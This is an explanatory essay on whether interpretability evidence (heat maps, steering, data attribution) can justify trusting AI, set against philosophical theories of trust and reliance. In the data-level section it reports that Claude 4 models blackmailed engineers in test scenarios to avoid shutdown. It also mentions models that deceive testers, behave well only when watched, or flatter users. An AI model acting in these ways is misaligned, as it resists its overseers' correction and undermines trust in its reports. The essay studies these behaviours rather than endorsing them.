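# Can interpretability findings justify trusting an AI system, and trust of what kind?

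## What interpretability findings are, and what it means to justify trust

Interpretability research tries to explain why AI systems behave as they do. Researchers study the numbers inside a system, examine its training data, or build tools that produce an explanation for each output. Many of them hope that this work will let people trust AI. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) expect that understanding the mechanisms inside AI systems would help people trust them, and so allow their use in safety-critical settings. But a finding can raise people's confidence in a system without giving them a good reason for it, and people may not act on a good reason when a finding does provide one. Whether the hope is sound therefore depends on the kind of finding and on what "trust" means.

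### Why a trained network is opaque

An ordinary computer program does what a programmer told it to do. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, someone wrote that function. Most current AI systems are instead neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose the overall design, the training data and the training procedure. The procedure then adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are close to the wanted ones. Nobody picks the individual weights or decides what each should do. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, repeats a remark by Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that such systems are grown more than they are built.

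AI systems are opaque even to their developers, who can print out every weight but can't explain what the weights do together. Guessing from how a person would do the task is risky. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. They also describe a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method researchers worked out only after the network had learned it.

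Testing a network can still reveal a good deal about it. Such behavioural evidence comes from inputs and outputs alone, so its weakness is that quite different computations can produce the same outputs on the cases tested. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem with chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of their images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by the pneumonia rate of their hospital system scored 0.861 on the combined test set, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network could use the same difference, because networks could identify which of the two hospital systems an image came from almost without error. The pneumonia network trained on both sources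 scored 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The Indiana result is also behavioural evidence, and it exposed the problem without anyone looking inside the network. Better testing can help a lot, but Amodei thinks it helps least with detecting deception, since a deceptive system would presumably behave well when tested. He compares testing for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

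### Post-hoc explanations: a heat map over an X-ray

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate tool, or the model itself, produces after the fact. The heat map is a familiar kind. *CheXNet* (2017), the pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues reproduced, came with one. Late in its processing the network holds a set of small grids, each of which records how strongly some learned visual pattern appears at each place in the image. The network also has a weight for how much each pattern counts towards a diagnosis. The map for diagnosis $c$ is the weighted sum of the grids:

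$$M_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} f_k$$

Here $f_k$ is the grid for pattern $k$ and $w_{c,k}$ is that pattern's weight. Software enlarges the result and lays it over the X-ray, so a doctor sees a bright patch where the evidence for pneumonia was supposedly strongest.

A doctor will naturally read the highlighted patch on a heat map as the network's reason. Whether that is right depends on the map's faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks like recently published COVID-19 detectors and drew heat maps for them. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the side markers, small labels that show which side of the patient is which. The style of these markers differed between the sources of the positive and the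 negative images. The team then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Both changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. On images from other hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

The heat map here raised a suspicion, and the swap turned it into a finding. Without the swap, it would have been hard to say how far to trust the map, partly because heat maps vary with the method used to make them. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, a later comparison of such systems, both mapping methods highlighted the lower lungs, but the finer-grained one also highlighted heart-monitor wiring and annotations.

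### Mechanistic evidence: a direction that changes behaviour

Mechanistic evidence concerns the internal computations that cause a model's behaviour. A network processes its input in layers, and an activation is the list of numbers it computes at one layer for one piece of input, such as a word. Just as two numbers can define an arrow on a map, several thousand numbers can define a direction in a space with several thousand dimensions. Much of the research assumes that some of these directions correspond to concepts.

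Researchers call such an internal pattern a feature. They also use the word for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mean a direction in the model's activations or the bridge as a topic of the text, and researchers need evidence to show that the direction represents the bridge.

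Researchers commonly look for features in two ways. A probe is a small classifier that they train to predict a chosen property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations. It detects a correlation, so the network may not use the information the probe finds. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions. Researchers don't choose a property in advance, but work out afterwards what each entry seems to represent. The method became popular because single neurons often appeared to respond to several unrelated things, though researchers dispute how common this is. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

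Steering is the step from observing a direction to using it: researchers alter the activations while the model runs and watch what changes. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a common recipe for finding the direction, which is to subtract one average from another:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{positive}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{negative}}]$$

The $h$ terms are activations recorded on text that shows the behaviour of interest and on text that does not. Subtracting one set from the other cancels much of what they have in common, and researchers add a scaled copy of the remainder, $v$, back into the model as it writes. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) used five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions for each concept, which gave 500 differences to average at each layer.

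The best-known demonstration instead used a dictionary entry, the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Anthropic's researchers amplified it in one of the company's models, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed one thing inside the network and its behaviour changed as a result. But a feature that drives behaviour when amplified far beyond its normal strength may play a smaller or different part in everyday use.

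Mechanistic and behavioural evidence complement each other. Williams and colleagues argue that an internal part explains something only once researchers have shown its effect on what the system does. By that standard, the bridge feature would not have explained anything if changing it had left the conversations the same.

### Data-level evidence: a behaviour and its training documents

Data-level evidence links a behaviour to what developers trained the model on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on expectations from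 pretraining, the early stage in which it learns from an enormous body of text, including a lot of science fiction about AIs that behave badly. They favour this explanation over another they considered, that Anthropic's later training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail.

Two results fit this account. The model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Misbehaviour also fell when the team trained models on new stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which were specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger set of these stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

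So stories can shift this behaviour. The experiment is weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause, and the team did not trace the behaviour to particular documents. Data attribution methods aim to do that. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes the general form. Researchers first express the behaviour as a number, such as the model's total error on a chosen set of examples. A training document's influence score is how much that number would change if the document had counted for more, or less, in training.

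### What causes trust and what warrants it

Any of these findings might persuade someone, but whether it should is a separate question. The literature on trust in AI distinguishes trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, the property of a system that makes trust in it fitting. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) stresses that trustworthiness influences trust without determining it, since a user's expertise and personality also matter. Many things can cause an attitude without warranting it. Evidence warrants an attitude or decision when it is good enough to make the attitude or decision reasonable.

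Consider two imaginary X-ray readers. One shows the doctor a coloured map with every diagnosis, and in the cases she happens to examine the colour falls on the lungs. In fact the system leans heavily on side markers, like the networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained. The other gives a bare probability and no reasons, but it really does detect disease, and its accuracy has held up for years at a range of hospitals. The doctor may well prefer the first. The maps have caused her trust and do not warrant it, while the second system's record warrants more reliance than she gives it. (The record is not conclusive. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts work equally well at new hospitals, so that even outside testing can miss them.)

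Suppose someone now gives the doctor the maps in which the side markers light up, along with the results of the swap. The system is as faulty as before, but the doctor has a better explanation, which justifies distrusting the system. That is a good outcome for interpretability. An explanation can also make a mediocre system more useful. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a model that is right only half the time. If an explanation reveals that the model's errors fall mostly on certain types of case, a user can rely on the model for the others, although its overall accuracy has not changed.

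Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If people trusted the system because of its polished interface, their trust won't change when its predictions get worse, which shows that it was unwarranted. This standard is slightly stricter than requiring good evidence. A hospital might test an untrustworthy system carefully and, by bad luck, get good results. It would have good reason to rely on the system, but its trust would still be unwarranted by this definition. For someone who must decide before the outcome is known, the quality of the evidence is what matters, but the test is still useful for identifying explanations that merely reassure people.

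*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that explanation has limits even in ideal conditions, and that people who reach those limits may fall back on trust. Spurious explanations are especially harmful then, because they encourage trust when people can no longer check.

### Three questions, asked by different people

When someone asks whether interpretability makes AI trustworthy, they could be asking any of three things.

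Relying on a system means acting on the assumption that it will perform as expected. A good test record is direct evidence of this and may be enough to justify reliance. An interpretability finding helps if it shows whether that record will carry over to new cases, as the discovery about side markers did.

Trust is reliance plus something more, such as an expectation of goodwill or a belief in a commitment. Even a long record of correct diagnoses is little evidence of goodwill. Philosophers disagree about what more trust requires and whether a machine can meet that requirement.

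Whether a system deserves trust is a fact about the system, regardless of whether anyone relies on it. Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy only with respect to a particular "contract", meaning a specific thing that people count on it to do. A network might meet the contract of detecting pneumonia at one hospital but fail the contract of performing equally well for patients of different races.

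The answers can also depend on who is asking. A developer has the weights and the training data, and can run the swap experiment or retrain the model. Williams and colleagues describe mechanistic research as aiming at insight for researchers and developers rather than for end users or the general public. A doctor who uses the finished product knows enough medicine to see that a bright patch over a side marker makes no sense as a sign of disease, but when the patch falls on the lungs she usually cannot tell whether the map is faithful. So the same evidence might justify a developer in releasing a system for further trials but not justify the doctor in following it against her own judgement.

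The patient has less to go on than either. Jacovi and colleagues observe that a lay person cannot gain trust by inspecting a model's reasoning on an expert task, however simple the model, because they have no prior idea of what good reasoning on that task looks like. They can instead rely on the opinion of experts who have examined the model. Jacovi and colleagues note that whether those experts deserve to be believed is a question about trust between people.

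## Reliance, trust and trustworthiness in philosophy

A patient who accepts an expert's opinion of an AI system is trusting a person. Philosophers had theories of that kind of trust well before they considered machines, and most of them treat trust as reliance plus something else. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) call this addition the "extra factor", a phrase they take from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. The evidence needed to justify trust in an AI system depends on what the extra factor is. If trust requires goodwill, a finding about a model's internals must show something like goodwill to justify trust. If trust is just a settled habit of not checking, evidence that the model rarely fails might be enough.

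Reliance is less controversial than trust. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that people rely on ticket sellers, microwave doors and tides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites Richard Holton's view that to rely on an event, people need only plan around it, even if they doubt it will happen. So a doctor can rely on software she is unsure about, perhaps because nobody else can read the scan at night.

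An imaginary failure helps to compare the different theories of trust. A hospital uses software to read chest X-rays, and the developer has promised to retest it whenever the hospital changes its X-ray machines. The hospital changes them and tells the developer, who never runs the test. Soon afterwards a woman comes in with a cough. The software reads images from the new machines poorly and reports no sign of pneumonia. Her doctor sends her home without looking closely at the scan, and a week later she is in intensive care. The doctor, the hospital and the patient all relied on something that failed, but whether any of them was betrayed, and by whom, depends on what trust is.

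### Goodwill and the readiness to feel betrayed

The modern discussion starts with Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which argues that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. Baier imagines a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go may continue to shop there, counting on new security guards to scare off poisoners. They still rely on their fellow shoppers but no longer trust them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, also relied on him without trusting him. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had never counted on his attitude towards them.

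Baier first defines trust as accepted vulnerability to ill will (or a lack of goodwill) that is possible but not expected. She adds that people usually trust someone with a particular thing, such as a child or a secret, and leave that person some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has overstepped the limits of that discretion, however kind his intentions. In a later lecture, *Trust*, she also includes a belief in the trusted person's competence.

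Software can be competent, and a hospital can leave it to sort scans without asking about each one. The obstacle to trusting it is that it may lack goodwill. An X-ray classifier turns an image into a probability, and nothing in that process resembles caring about a patient. Language models are a less clear case, since one might contain internal states that work somewhat like concern for the user. But a philosopher who thinks goodwill involves feeling would not count a state as goodwill just because it reliably produces considerate behaviour.

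On Baier's account, the X-ray software only disappointed the patient, but its developer may have betrayed her if the missed test resulted from indifference to people like her rather than an honest mistake. She had never heard of the developer, but Baier allows for trust that neither side is aware of.

Other philosophers doubt that goodwill is what distinguishes trust from mere reliance. People trust strangers without assuming they have goodwill, and Onora O'Neill points out that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Relying on someone's goodwill also doesn't always amount to trust. In an example of Holton's, a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money but doesn't trust her.

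Holton's own proposal, in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), is that someone who trusts is ready to feel betrayed if the other person fails, and grateful if she comes through. Holton calls this a participant stance, the stance people take towards those they regard as responsible for what they do. On this account, the trickster doesn't trust his victim. He will be annoyed if she keeps her money, but he never regarded her as owing him anything.

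A doctor can take this stance towards software, but it may not be appropriate. Resentment makes sense towards someone who can answer for an action by explaining it or apologising for it. Durán and Pozzi observe that demanding an apology from a car would be inappropriate. A language model can produce an apology and an explanation, but the explanation may not match what caused the error, and the model loses nothing by apologising. In the hospital case, the software's failure again warrants only disappointment, and the developer's staff owe the hospital and the patient an answer.

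Karen Jones (1996) kept goodwill in her early account of trust, on which trusting someone means being optimistic about her goodwill and competence, and also expecting that the thought of our counting on her will move her to act as we hope. This expectation explains why trust is sometimes unwelcome, since people can be glad to be thought kind and still mind when others count on them for things they never agreed to do. Jones later dropped the goodwill requirement because goodwill, understood narrowly, excludes too many trustworthy people and, understood broadly, covers almost any positive motive. She still held that a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a reason to act.

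Researchers could look for part of this in a model. An X-ray classifier receives only the image, so it has no information about who depends on the result. A language model receives the conversation, and researchers could test whether it represents the user's dependence and whether changing that representation changes its answer. Durán and Pozzi describe a similar proposal by the philosopher Chen, who thinks AI systems have some purposes derived from their makers and that engineers can give them a disposition to prove reliable when people trust them. The hospital's software had no such disposition, so on Jones's account it disappointed people without betraying them. The developer knew that the hospital was counting on the retest, but this did not influence what it did, which looks like betrayal.

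The optimism in Jones's account of trust also affects how a truster treats evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her remark that it "restricts the inferences" we draw about what someone is likely to do. When a trusted friend is late, we think of traffic before we think of contempt. This habit is good in friendship but risky in radiology. A doctor who is this optimistic about the software might explain away a heat map that highlights a side marker, even though such a doctor most needs that finding.

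### Interests and commitments

Russell Hardin bases trustworthiness on self-interest rather than goodwill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that trustworthy people want to maintain their relationship with the truster, so they treat the truster's interests as part of their own. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest. For example, a mechanic who wants repeat business has a selfish reason to fix the brakes properly.

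The X-ray software has no relationship to maintain. Its developer has one with the hospital that pays for the software. The patient's interests matter to the developer only so far as the hospital notices when patients come to harm, so the developer had little reason to hurry over a fault that nobody would detect for months. The hospital misjudged these incentives, but it's less clear that Hardin's theory can explain why anyone should feel betrayed. The encyclopedia entry describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. If that objection is right, Hardin has described a kind of reliability, and the patient has been disappointed rather than betrayed. An AI agent that a company had trained to keep users coming back would come closer than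 a classifier to having an interest in maintaining a relationship, but the example suggests that this should not reassure users.

Hawley's account, which she introduced in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), makes motives irrelevant, so a surgeon who dislikes her patients could still be perfectly trustworthy. Kelsall, a philosopher who defends a variant of the account, reports that Hawley later defined trust as believing that someone has committed herself to something and relying on her to follow through. A commitment can be explicit, like a promise, or implicit. For example, someone who answers a question about whether there is any beer in the fridge implicitly commits herself to answering truthfully.

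A commitment gives others a claim on whoever made it, which makes it hard to see how software could have commitments. A program that prints "no sign of pneumonia" seems to give the kind of answer that commits a speaker, but the hospital has no claim on the program and can make demands only of the developer. The "contracts" of Jacovi and colleagues, which Ferrario traces back to Hawley, avoid this problem because they don't suppose that the model promised anything.

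Hawley's theory is clearest on the hospital case. The software disappointed everyone. The developer betrayed the hospital by breaking an explicit commitment to it, whatever the reason. The doctor may also have betrayed the patient, since a doctor who agrees to examine someone implicitly commits herself to taking proper care. If the developer had run the retest and openly reported that the software misses a small share of cases, and the doctor had looked at the scan carefully, the software and the doctor might still both have missed this patient's pneumonia. In that case no one would have broken a commitment, and the patient would have been terribly unlucky but not betrayed.

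### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

All of these accounts, except perhaps Hardin's, can distinguish trust from reliance only if the trusted party is an agent. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust without this requirement, in which a person relies on something without questioning its reliability. A climber who trusts her rope in this way no longer wonders whether it will hold.

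Nguyen illustrates how trust differs from reliance with advice from a trail-running manual not to trust wooden bridges and stiles. Runners often have nowhere else to step and must rely on them anyway, so the advice is to slow down and keep paying attention. This kind of trust is a general disposition that comes in degrees, and someone who has it can still occasionally question what they trust. Nguyen thinks people with limited time and attention could not manage without it.

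Nguyen argues that a rope can betray someone because unquestioning trust makes an outside thing part of a person's own thinking and acting. When the thing fails, the shock is like that of a failing memory or an unsteady hand. He does not claim that the rope deserves moral criticism. He admits that philosophers who work on trust tend to find "betrayed by the ground" a bizarre expression, but points out that earthquake survivors do talk about the ground this way.

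Nguyen thinks it is often wrong to treat trust in an object as trust in whoever made it. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about how worn it is, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't help her. He adds that the makers of machine learning systems often do not understand how the systems work. Interpretability research could weaken this point, because the better developers understand a model, the more reasonable it becomes to hold them responsible for what it does.

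Software easily meets Nguyen's condition, because anything can. People can stop questioning a terrible system as well as an excellent one, so whether trust is wise matters more here than whether it is possible. The doctor in the hospital case had stopped looking closely at the scans, so she trusted the software, and it betrayed her in the limited sense in which her own memory might. A colleague who compared every report with the image would have relied on the software without trusting it. The error would only have disappointed her, and she might well have caught it.

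### Whether people can only rely on AI

Some philosophers conclude that "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. Durán and Pozzi describe Ryan's 2020 argument, which covers three kinds of theory of trust. Some theories base trust on the other party's goodwill, which an AI system doesn't have. Others base it on what the other party ought to do, but an AI system cannot bear responsibility for failing to do it. The third kind treats trust as a calculation of how likely the other party is to perform. An AI system can satisfy this kind of theory, but Ryan thinks it describes reliance, because it cannot explain why a breach of trust feels different from a breakdown. He recommends replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or dropping the term.

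Several writers add that talk of trusting AI does harm. Joanna Bryson expects companies to blame a system's supposed autonomy for failures that are their own responsibility. DeCamp and Tilburt worry that patients who judge trust by accuracy will come to undervalue what they get from human doctors. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues argue in *Before and beyond trust* that trust is at best an ineffective basis for the public's relationship with medical AI. Al argues in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that using a system without knowing how it works does not show trust in it, because trust has a function that is missing between people and AI.

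The hospital case supports much of this argument. On each account that ties trust to goodwill, answerability or commitment, the software can disappoint the patient, but only people can betray them. The argument is strongest on answerability, because no discovery about a network's weights would let the patient hold it to account. That depends largely on laws and on what people are prepared to treat as responsible. The claim that AI has no motives is plainly true of an X-ray classifier but less obviously true of a language model that pursues a goal through a long series of actions. What drives such a model is partly an empirical question that interpretability researchers can investigate. If they found a stable tendency to protect users' interests, Ryan could still deny that it was goodwill, but users would have learned something they could not easily learn from the model's past performance.

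Other philosophers have tried to make room for trust in AI, and Durán and Pozzi find a difficulty with each attempt:

- Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI. Their model is the Berlin key, which its user cannot remove without locking the door, so that the key itself helps to enforce a rule. They think that if a system is highly interpretable, people have good reason to trust its "intentions" in this weak sense. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such thin agency can support the expectations that come with trust. There is also a gap in the step from interpretability to trust, because an interpretable system may turn out to have been relying on side markers all along.
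- Nickel says that a doctor trusts a system when she gives it authority over some decision and expects it to work as it should. The moral obligation falls on the people who built it, so in the hospital case the developer wrongs the doctor through the software. Durán and Pozzi reply that this may really be trust in the developer.
- Sutrop accepts that conclusion: only the people and institutions behind a system are proper objects of trust. But they cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do.
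- Ferrario and colleagues, in earlier work, count a doctor as trusting a system once she relies on it without monitoring it. Durán and Pozzi ask why that is more than reliance, since people often rely on things without constantly checking them.

Ferrario also questions the starting point of Ryan's argument. Philosophers have no agreed theory of trust between people, and every candidate has counterexamples, so choosing one as the test for machines needs its own justification. *Keep Trusting* proposes treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a common core. By contrast, *Trusting as a Moral Act*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, grounds trust in moral responsibility and defends applying that view to trust in AI systems.

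Restricting trust to agents has a further drawback that its defenders have tended to overlook. Hawley defines distrust as believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on her to meet it. If software cannot have commitments, a doctor who thinks it dangerous can decline to rely on it, but strictly speaking she cannot distrust it. Critics of agent-centred accounts regard this as a loss, because people need to express suspicion of machines at least as much as confidence in them. Defenders could call such software "unreliable" instead, which is adequate for a scanner with a known error rate but less satisfactory for a chatbot that flatters its users to keep them talking.

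This dispute is partly about the word "trust". Ryan has a good case about trust in the sense that involves goodwill and responsibility, and it would be sensible to accept it while also accepting that people already have the attitude Nguyen describes towards many AI systems. Giving that attitude another name would not make it safer, and a doctor who has stopped checking a system would still need to know whether she has good reason not to check.

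### The monitoring puzzle

Interpretability research provides ways to check a system, but several philosophers think that checking conflicts with trusting. Baier calls trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they are healthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, monitoring someone beyond a certain point reduces one's trust in them. The conflict is especially sharp on Nguyen's account, in which trusting something means having stopped questioning it.

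Suppose the hospital attaches a probe to the X-ray software, and an engineer checks it for every scan before the doctor sees the report. The readings might give the doctor excellent grounds for relying on each report. But if the hospital insists on a reading every time because it thinks the software might fail, it does not trust the software in this sense. A husband who reads his wife's messages every evening and finds them innocent has evidence of her fidelity, but we would hardly say he trusts her. So a better probe could make it safer to rely on the software while replacing trust with checking.

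Ferrario builds his theory around this opposition. He treats trust as a measurable property of reliance. Other things being equal, trust is higher when the user spends less effort on monitoring, and when the user expects to gain more from relying, which depends in turn on the user's confidence in the system. All reliance involves some degree of trust. The theory leaves out goodwill and moral obligation, so on this view the hospital's software disappoints the doctor but does not betray her. Ferrario doesn't treat high trust as good in itself. He wants reliance to be appropriate, meaning that users follow correct outputs and reject incorrect ones, and he wants the system's real capabilities to cause that reliance. By these standards, the doctor who sent the patient home relied on the software inappropriately, although she trusted it a great deal.

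His main example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses AI to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, but this takes him great effort. He studies the documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him an interface to examine the system's technical details. His colleagues do equally well with much less effort. Bob relies on the system as appropriately as they do, but he trusts it less.

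The example also contains a reply to the puzzle, which is that inspection can come before trust and supply the reasons for it. Using the interface is a form of monitoring, so it lowers Bob's trust while he is doing it. But what he learns may justify him in checking less next time, and so in trusting more. Nguyen's account also allows this, since he says that unquestioning trust can arise from deliberation. A climber might examine a rope carefully on the ground and then give it no thought on the cliff. Ferrario suggests an experiment in which researchers would add an explanation tool to a medical AI system and follow its users over time. Trust might fall at first, while doctors explored the explanations, and rise later as they found less need to check. He acknowledges that the theory has not yet been systematically tested.

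The reply works only if the system stays much as it was when someone inspected it. Nguyen's climber needs to know what has happened to the rope since it was new. Developers update AI systems, and even a system that stays the same can meet new conditions, as the X-ray software did when the hospital changed its machines. An inspection from before the change would have supported the doctor's trust at the time but misled her afterwards. She needed to know that the software had passed its inspection and what sort of change would call for a new one.

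Another difficulty is that monitoring may not reveal why someone behaves well. Baier describes a husband who concludes that only the fear of punishment keeps his wife dutiful. He has moved from trust to reliance on a threat, and if he is sensible he will leave her almost no discretion. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would present a similar problem, even if it felt no fear. A mechanistic finding could show, as more observation could not, whether the good behaviour depends on the model's recognising that it is being watched.

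However, checks do not always show a lack of trust. Kelsall imagines a regulator that must treat three organisations alike, and inspects them all closely because it thinks only two are trustworthy. He argues that it still trusts those two, because it believes they would keep their commitments without the inspections. He rejects the common assumption that trusting someone requires actually relying on them. Ferrario reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Bob's hospital may require him to carry out certain checks however good the system is, but his trust can still grow as he becomes more confident in it.

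The checker and the truster can also be different people. If the hospital's engineer inspects the software regularly, the doctor can reasonably give it less thought, and the patient need not think about it at all. Part of the question then becomes whether the engineer deserves their confidence. Checking software is at least socially easier than checking a friend, because software can't be offended. *Baier's Hume* lists two opposite ways Baier thought trust could go wrong. The truster may end up testing constantly, or may become so anxious about giving offence that they allow no tests.

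Whether it matters that inspection replaces trust depends on what the trust was for. If the aim was to save a doctor's time, a tool that she must consult for every scan works against that aim, and Ferrario is right to count the effort as a drawback. But well-supported reliance with continuing checks may serve patients better than trust would, if the aim was to protect them.

### Which findings bear on which account

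The same finding can be strong evidence on one account of trust and nearly irrelevant on another.

| Account | What it requires of the trusted party | Findings about a model that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance alone | Performing as expected | Whether good test results depend on something that will be absent in new cases, such as a hospital's side markers |
| Goodwill (Baier) | Competence and goodwill towards the truster | What causes the model's considerate behaviour, and whether it continues when the model has no sign that anyone is watching; this would leave open whether the model cares |
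| Participant stance (Holton) | Being answerable for what it does | Whether the model's explanations of its own outputs are faithful; answerability also depends on law and social practice |
| Optimism (Jones, 1996) | Competence, goodwill and being moved by the thought that someone is counting on it | Whether the model represents the user's dependence on it, and whether changing that representation changes its behaviour |
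| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | A selfish reason to take the truster's interests into its own | What goals the model pursues, and whether its training rewarded keeping users at the expense of helping them |
| Commitment (Hawley) | Having a commitment and meeting it | Whether the model does what its developer promised, including in cases that ordinary tests missed |
| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | Nothing, for trust to be possible; being dependable enough to leave unchecked, for it to be wise | Whether the model has hidden faults that would matter in use, and which changes would make an earlier inspection out of date |
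| Trust as a property of reliance (Ferrario) | Capabilities that give users reason to rely on it with little monitoring | Whether what users learn about the model lets them check less and still reject its errors |

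## Theoretical arguments on whether justified reliance requires understanding

To rely on a system, a person needs good reason to expect that it will perform, but she doesn't need evidence of goodwill or commitment. Writers disagree about whether she, or an expert she can turn to, must also understand how the system works. Some think a good enough track record is sufficient. Others reply that every track record has gaps, and that knowledge of the mechanism can help fill them.

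### Warrant from reasoning and warrant from a record

Jacovi and colleagues hold that all trust in AI is contractual. A person trusts a model in this sense if she believes that it can keep a particular contract, knows that it might not, and accepts the risk. This kind of trust doesn't involve goodwill, so it is closer to what philosophers call reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that it can also be badly mistaken.

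Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a model intrinsic when it is warranted by the model's reasoning, and extrinsic when it is warranted by the model's record. They compare intrinsic trust to believing a doctor because she cites respectable studies, and extrinsic trust to believing her because her past diagnoses were correct.

Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the model really reasons, and that reasoning has to match what she already thinks good reasoning on the task looks like. Her expectation can be modest, for example that a text classifier should ignore the number of commas. A finding can therefore support intrinsic trust without fully explaining the model, but an unfaithful explanation can't, even if it looks sensible.

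Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the test. Ideally, only a model that can keep the contract would pass. The test cases must therefore have correct labels and resemble the cases the model will be used on, and those cases must not change much over time. The score must also measure what the contract is about, which can be hard to achieve. Fairness, for instance, has several formal measures, and no system can satisfy them all.

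### The case for relying on records

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. He treats a model's trustworthiness as a probability:

$$P\left(S(f, T, D) = 1 \mid B\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $T$ is the set of tasks in the contract, and $D$ describes the cases on which the model must perform them. $S$ equals 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. $B$ is the evidence about the model's behaviour, and the whole expression is a person's estimate of the chance of success given that evidence.

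Shen calls each item in $B$ a behaviour certificate, a piece of evidence paired with a conclusion about what the model will do. The evidence can be a test score or an interpretability finding. For example, if researchers discover that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, they can conclude that it will probably miss chocolate sauce without a spoon. On this view, a finding about a model's internals matters only for what it implies about the model's behaviour.

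He then sets out a ladder of access to a model:

| Level | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because she doesn't know the model exists |
| 1 | See some inputs and outputs, with limited ability to run the model |
| 2 | Run the model at will, without seeing inside |
| 3 | Run the model at will and understand how it reaches its decisions |

Shen argues that understanding is not necessary, because a contract concerns only behaviour, and someone at level 2 can evaluate the model without reaching level 3 by observing its behaviour on any task and any data. To argue that understanding is not sufficient either, Shen imagines someone who can study a model's workings but never run it. Programmers can judge a very short program by reading it, but they test longer ones. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some code of his: "I have only proved it correct, not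 tried it." Medical researchers likewise don't approve a drug just because its chemistry looks promising.

The first half of this argument is nearly true by definition, because "any data" includes cases the model will encounter in the future, which no tester has. Shen grants that testing can take enormous effort, and that where data from the contract are missing, people must infer the model's behaviour from other evidence. He thinks interpretability is useful here because it requires little data and can reveal a problem before anyone has defined the contract precisely. He finds it most useful for finding flaws, since a single discovery that a model reasons wrongly about something shows that it will fail on some inputs. Even dozens of discoveries that it learned the right things do not establish that it will perform well.

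The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked. London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible mechanism can be a worse guide than a careful trial.

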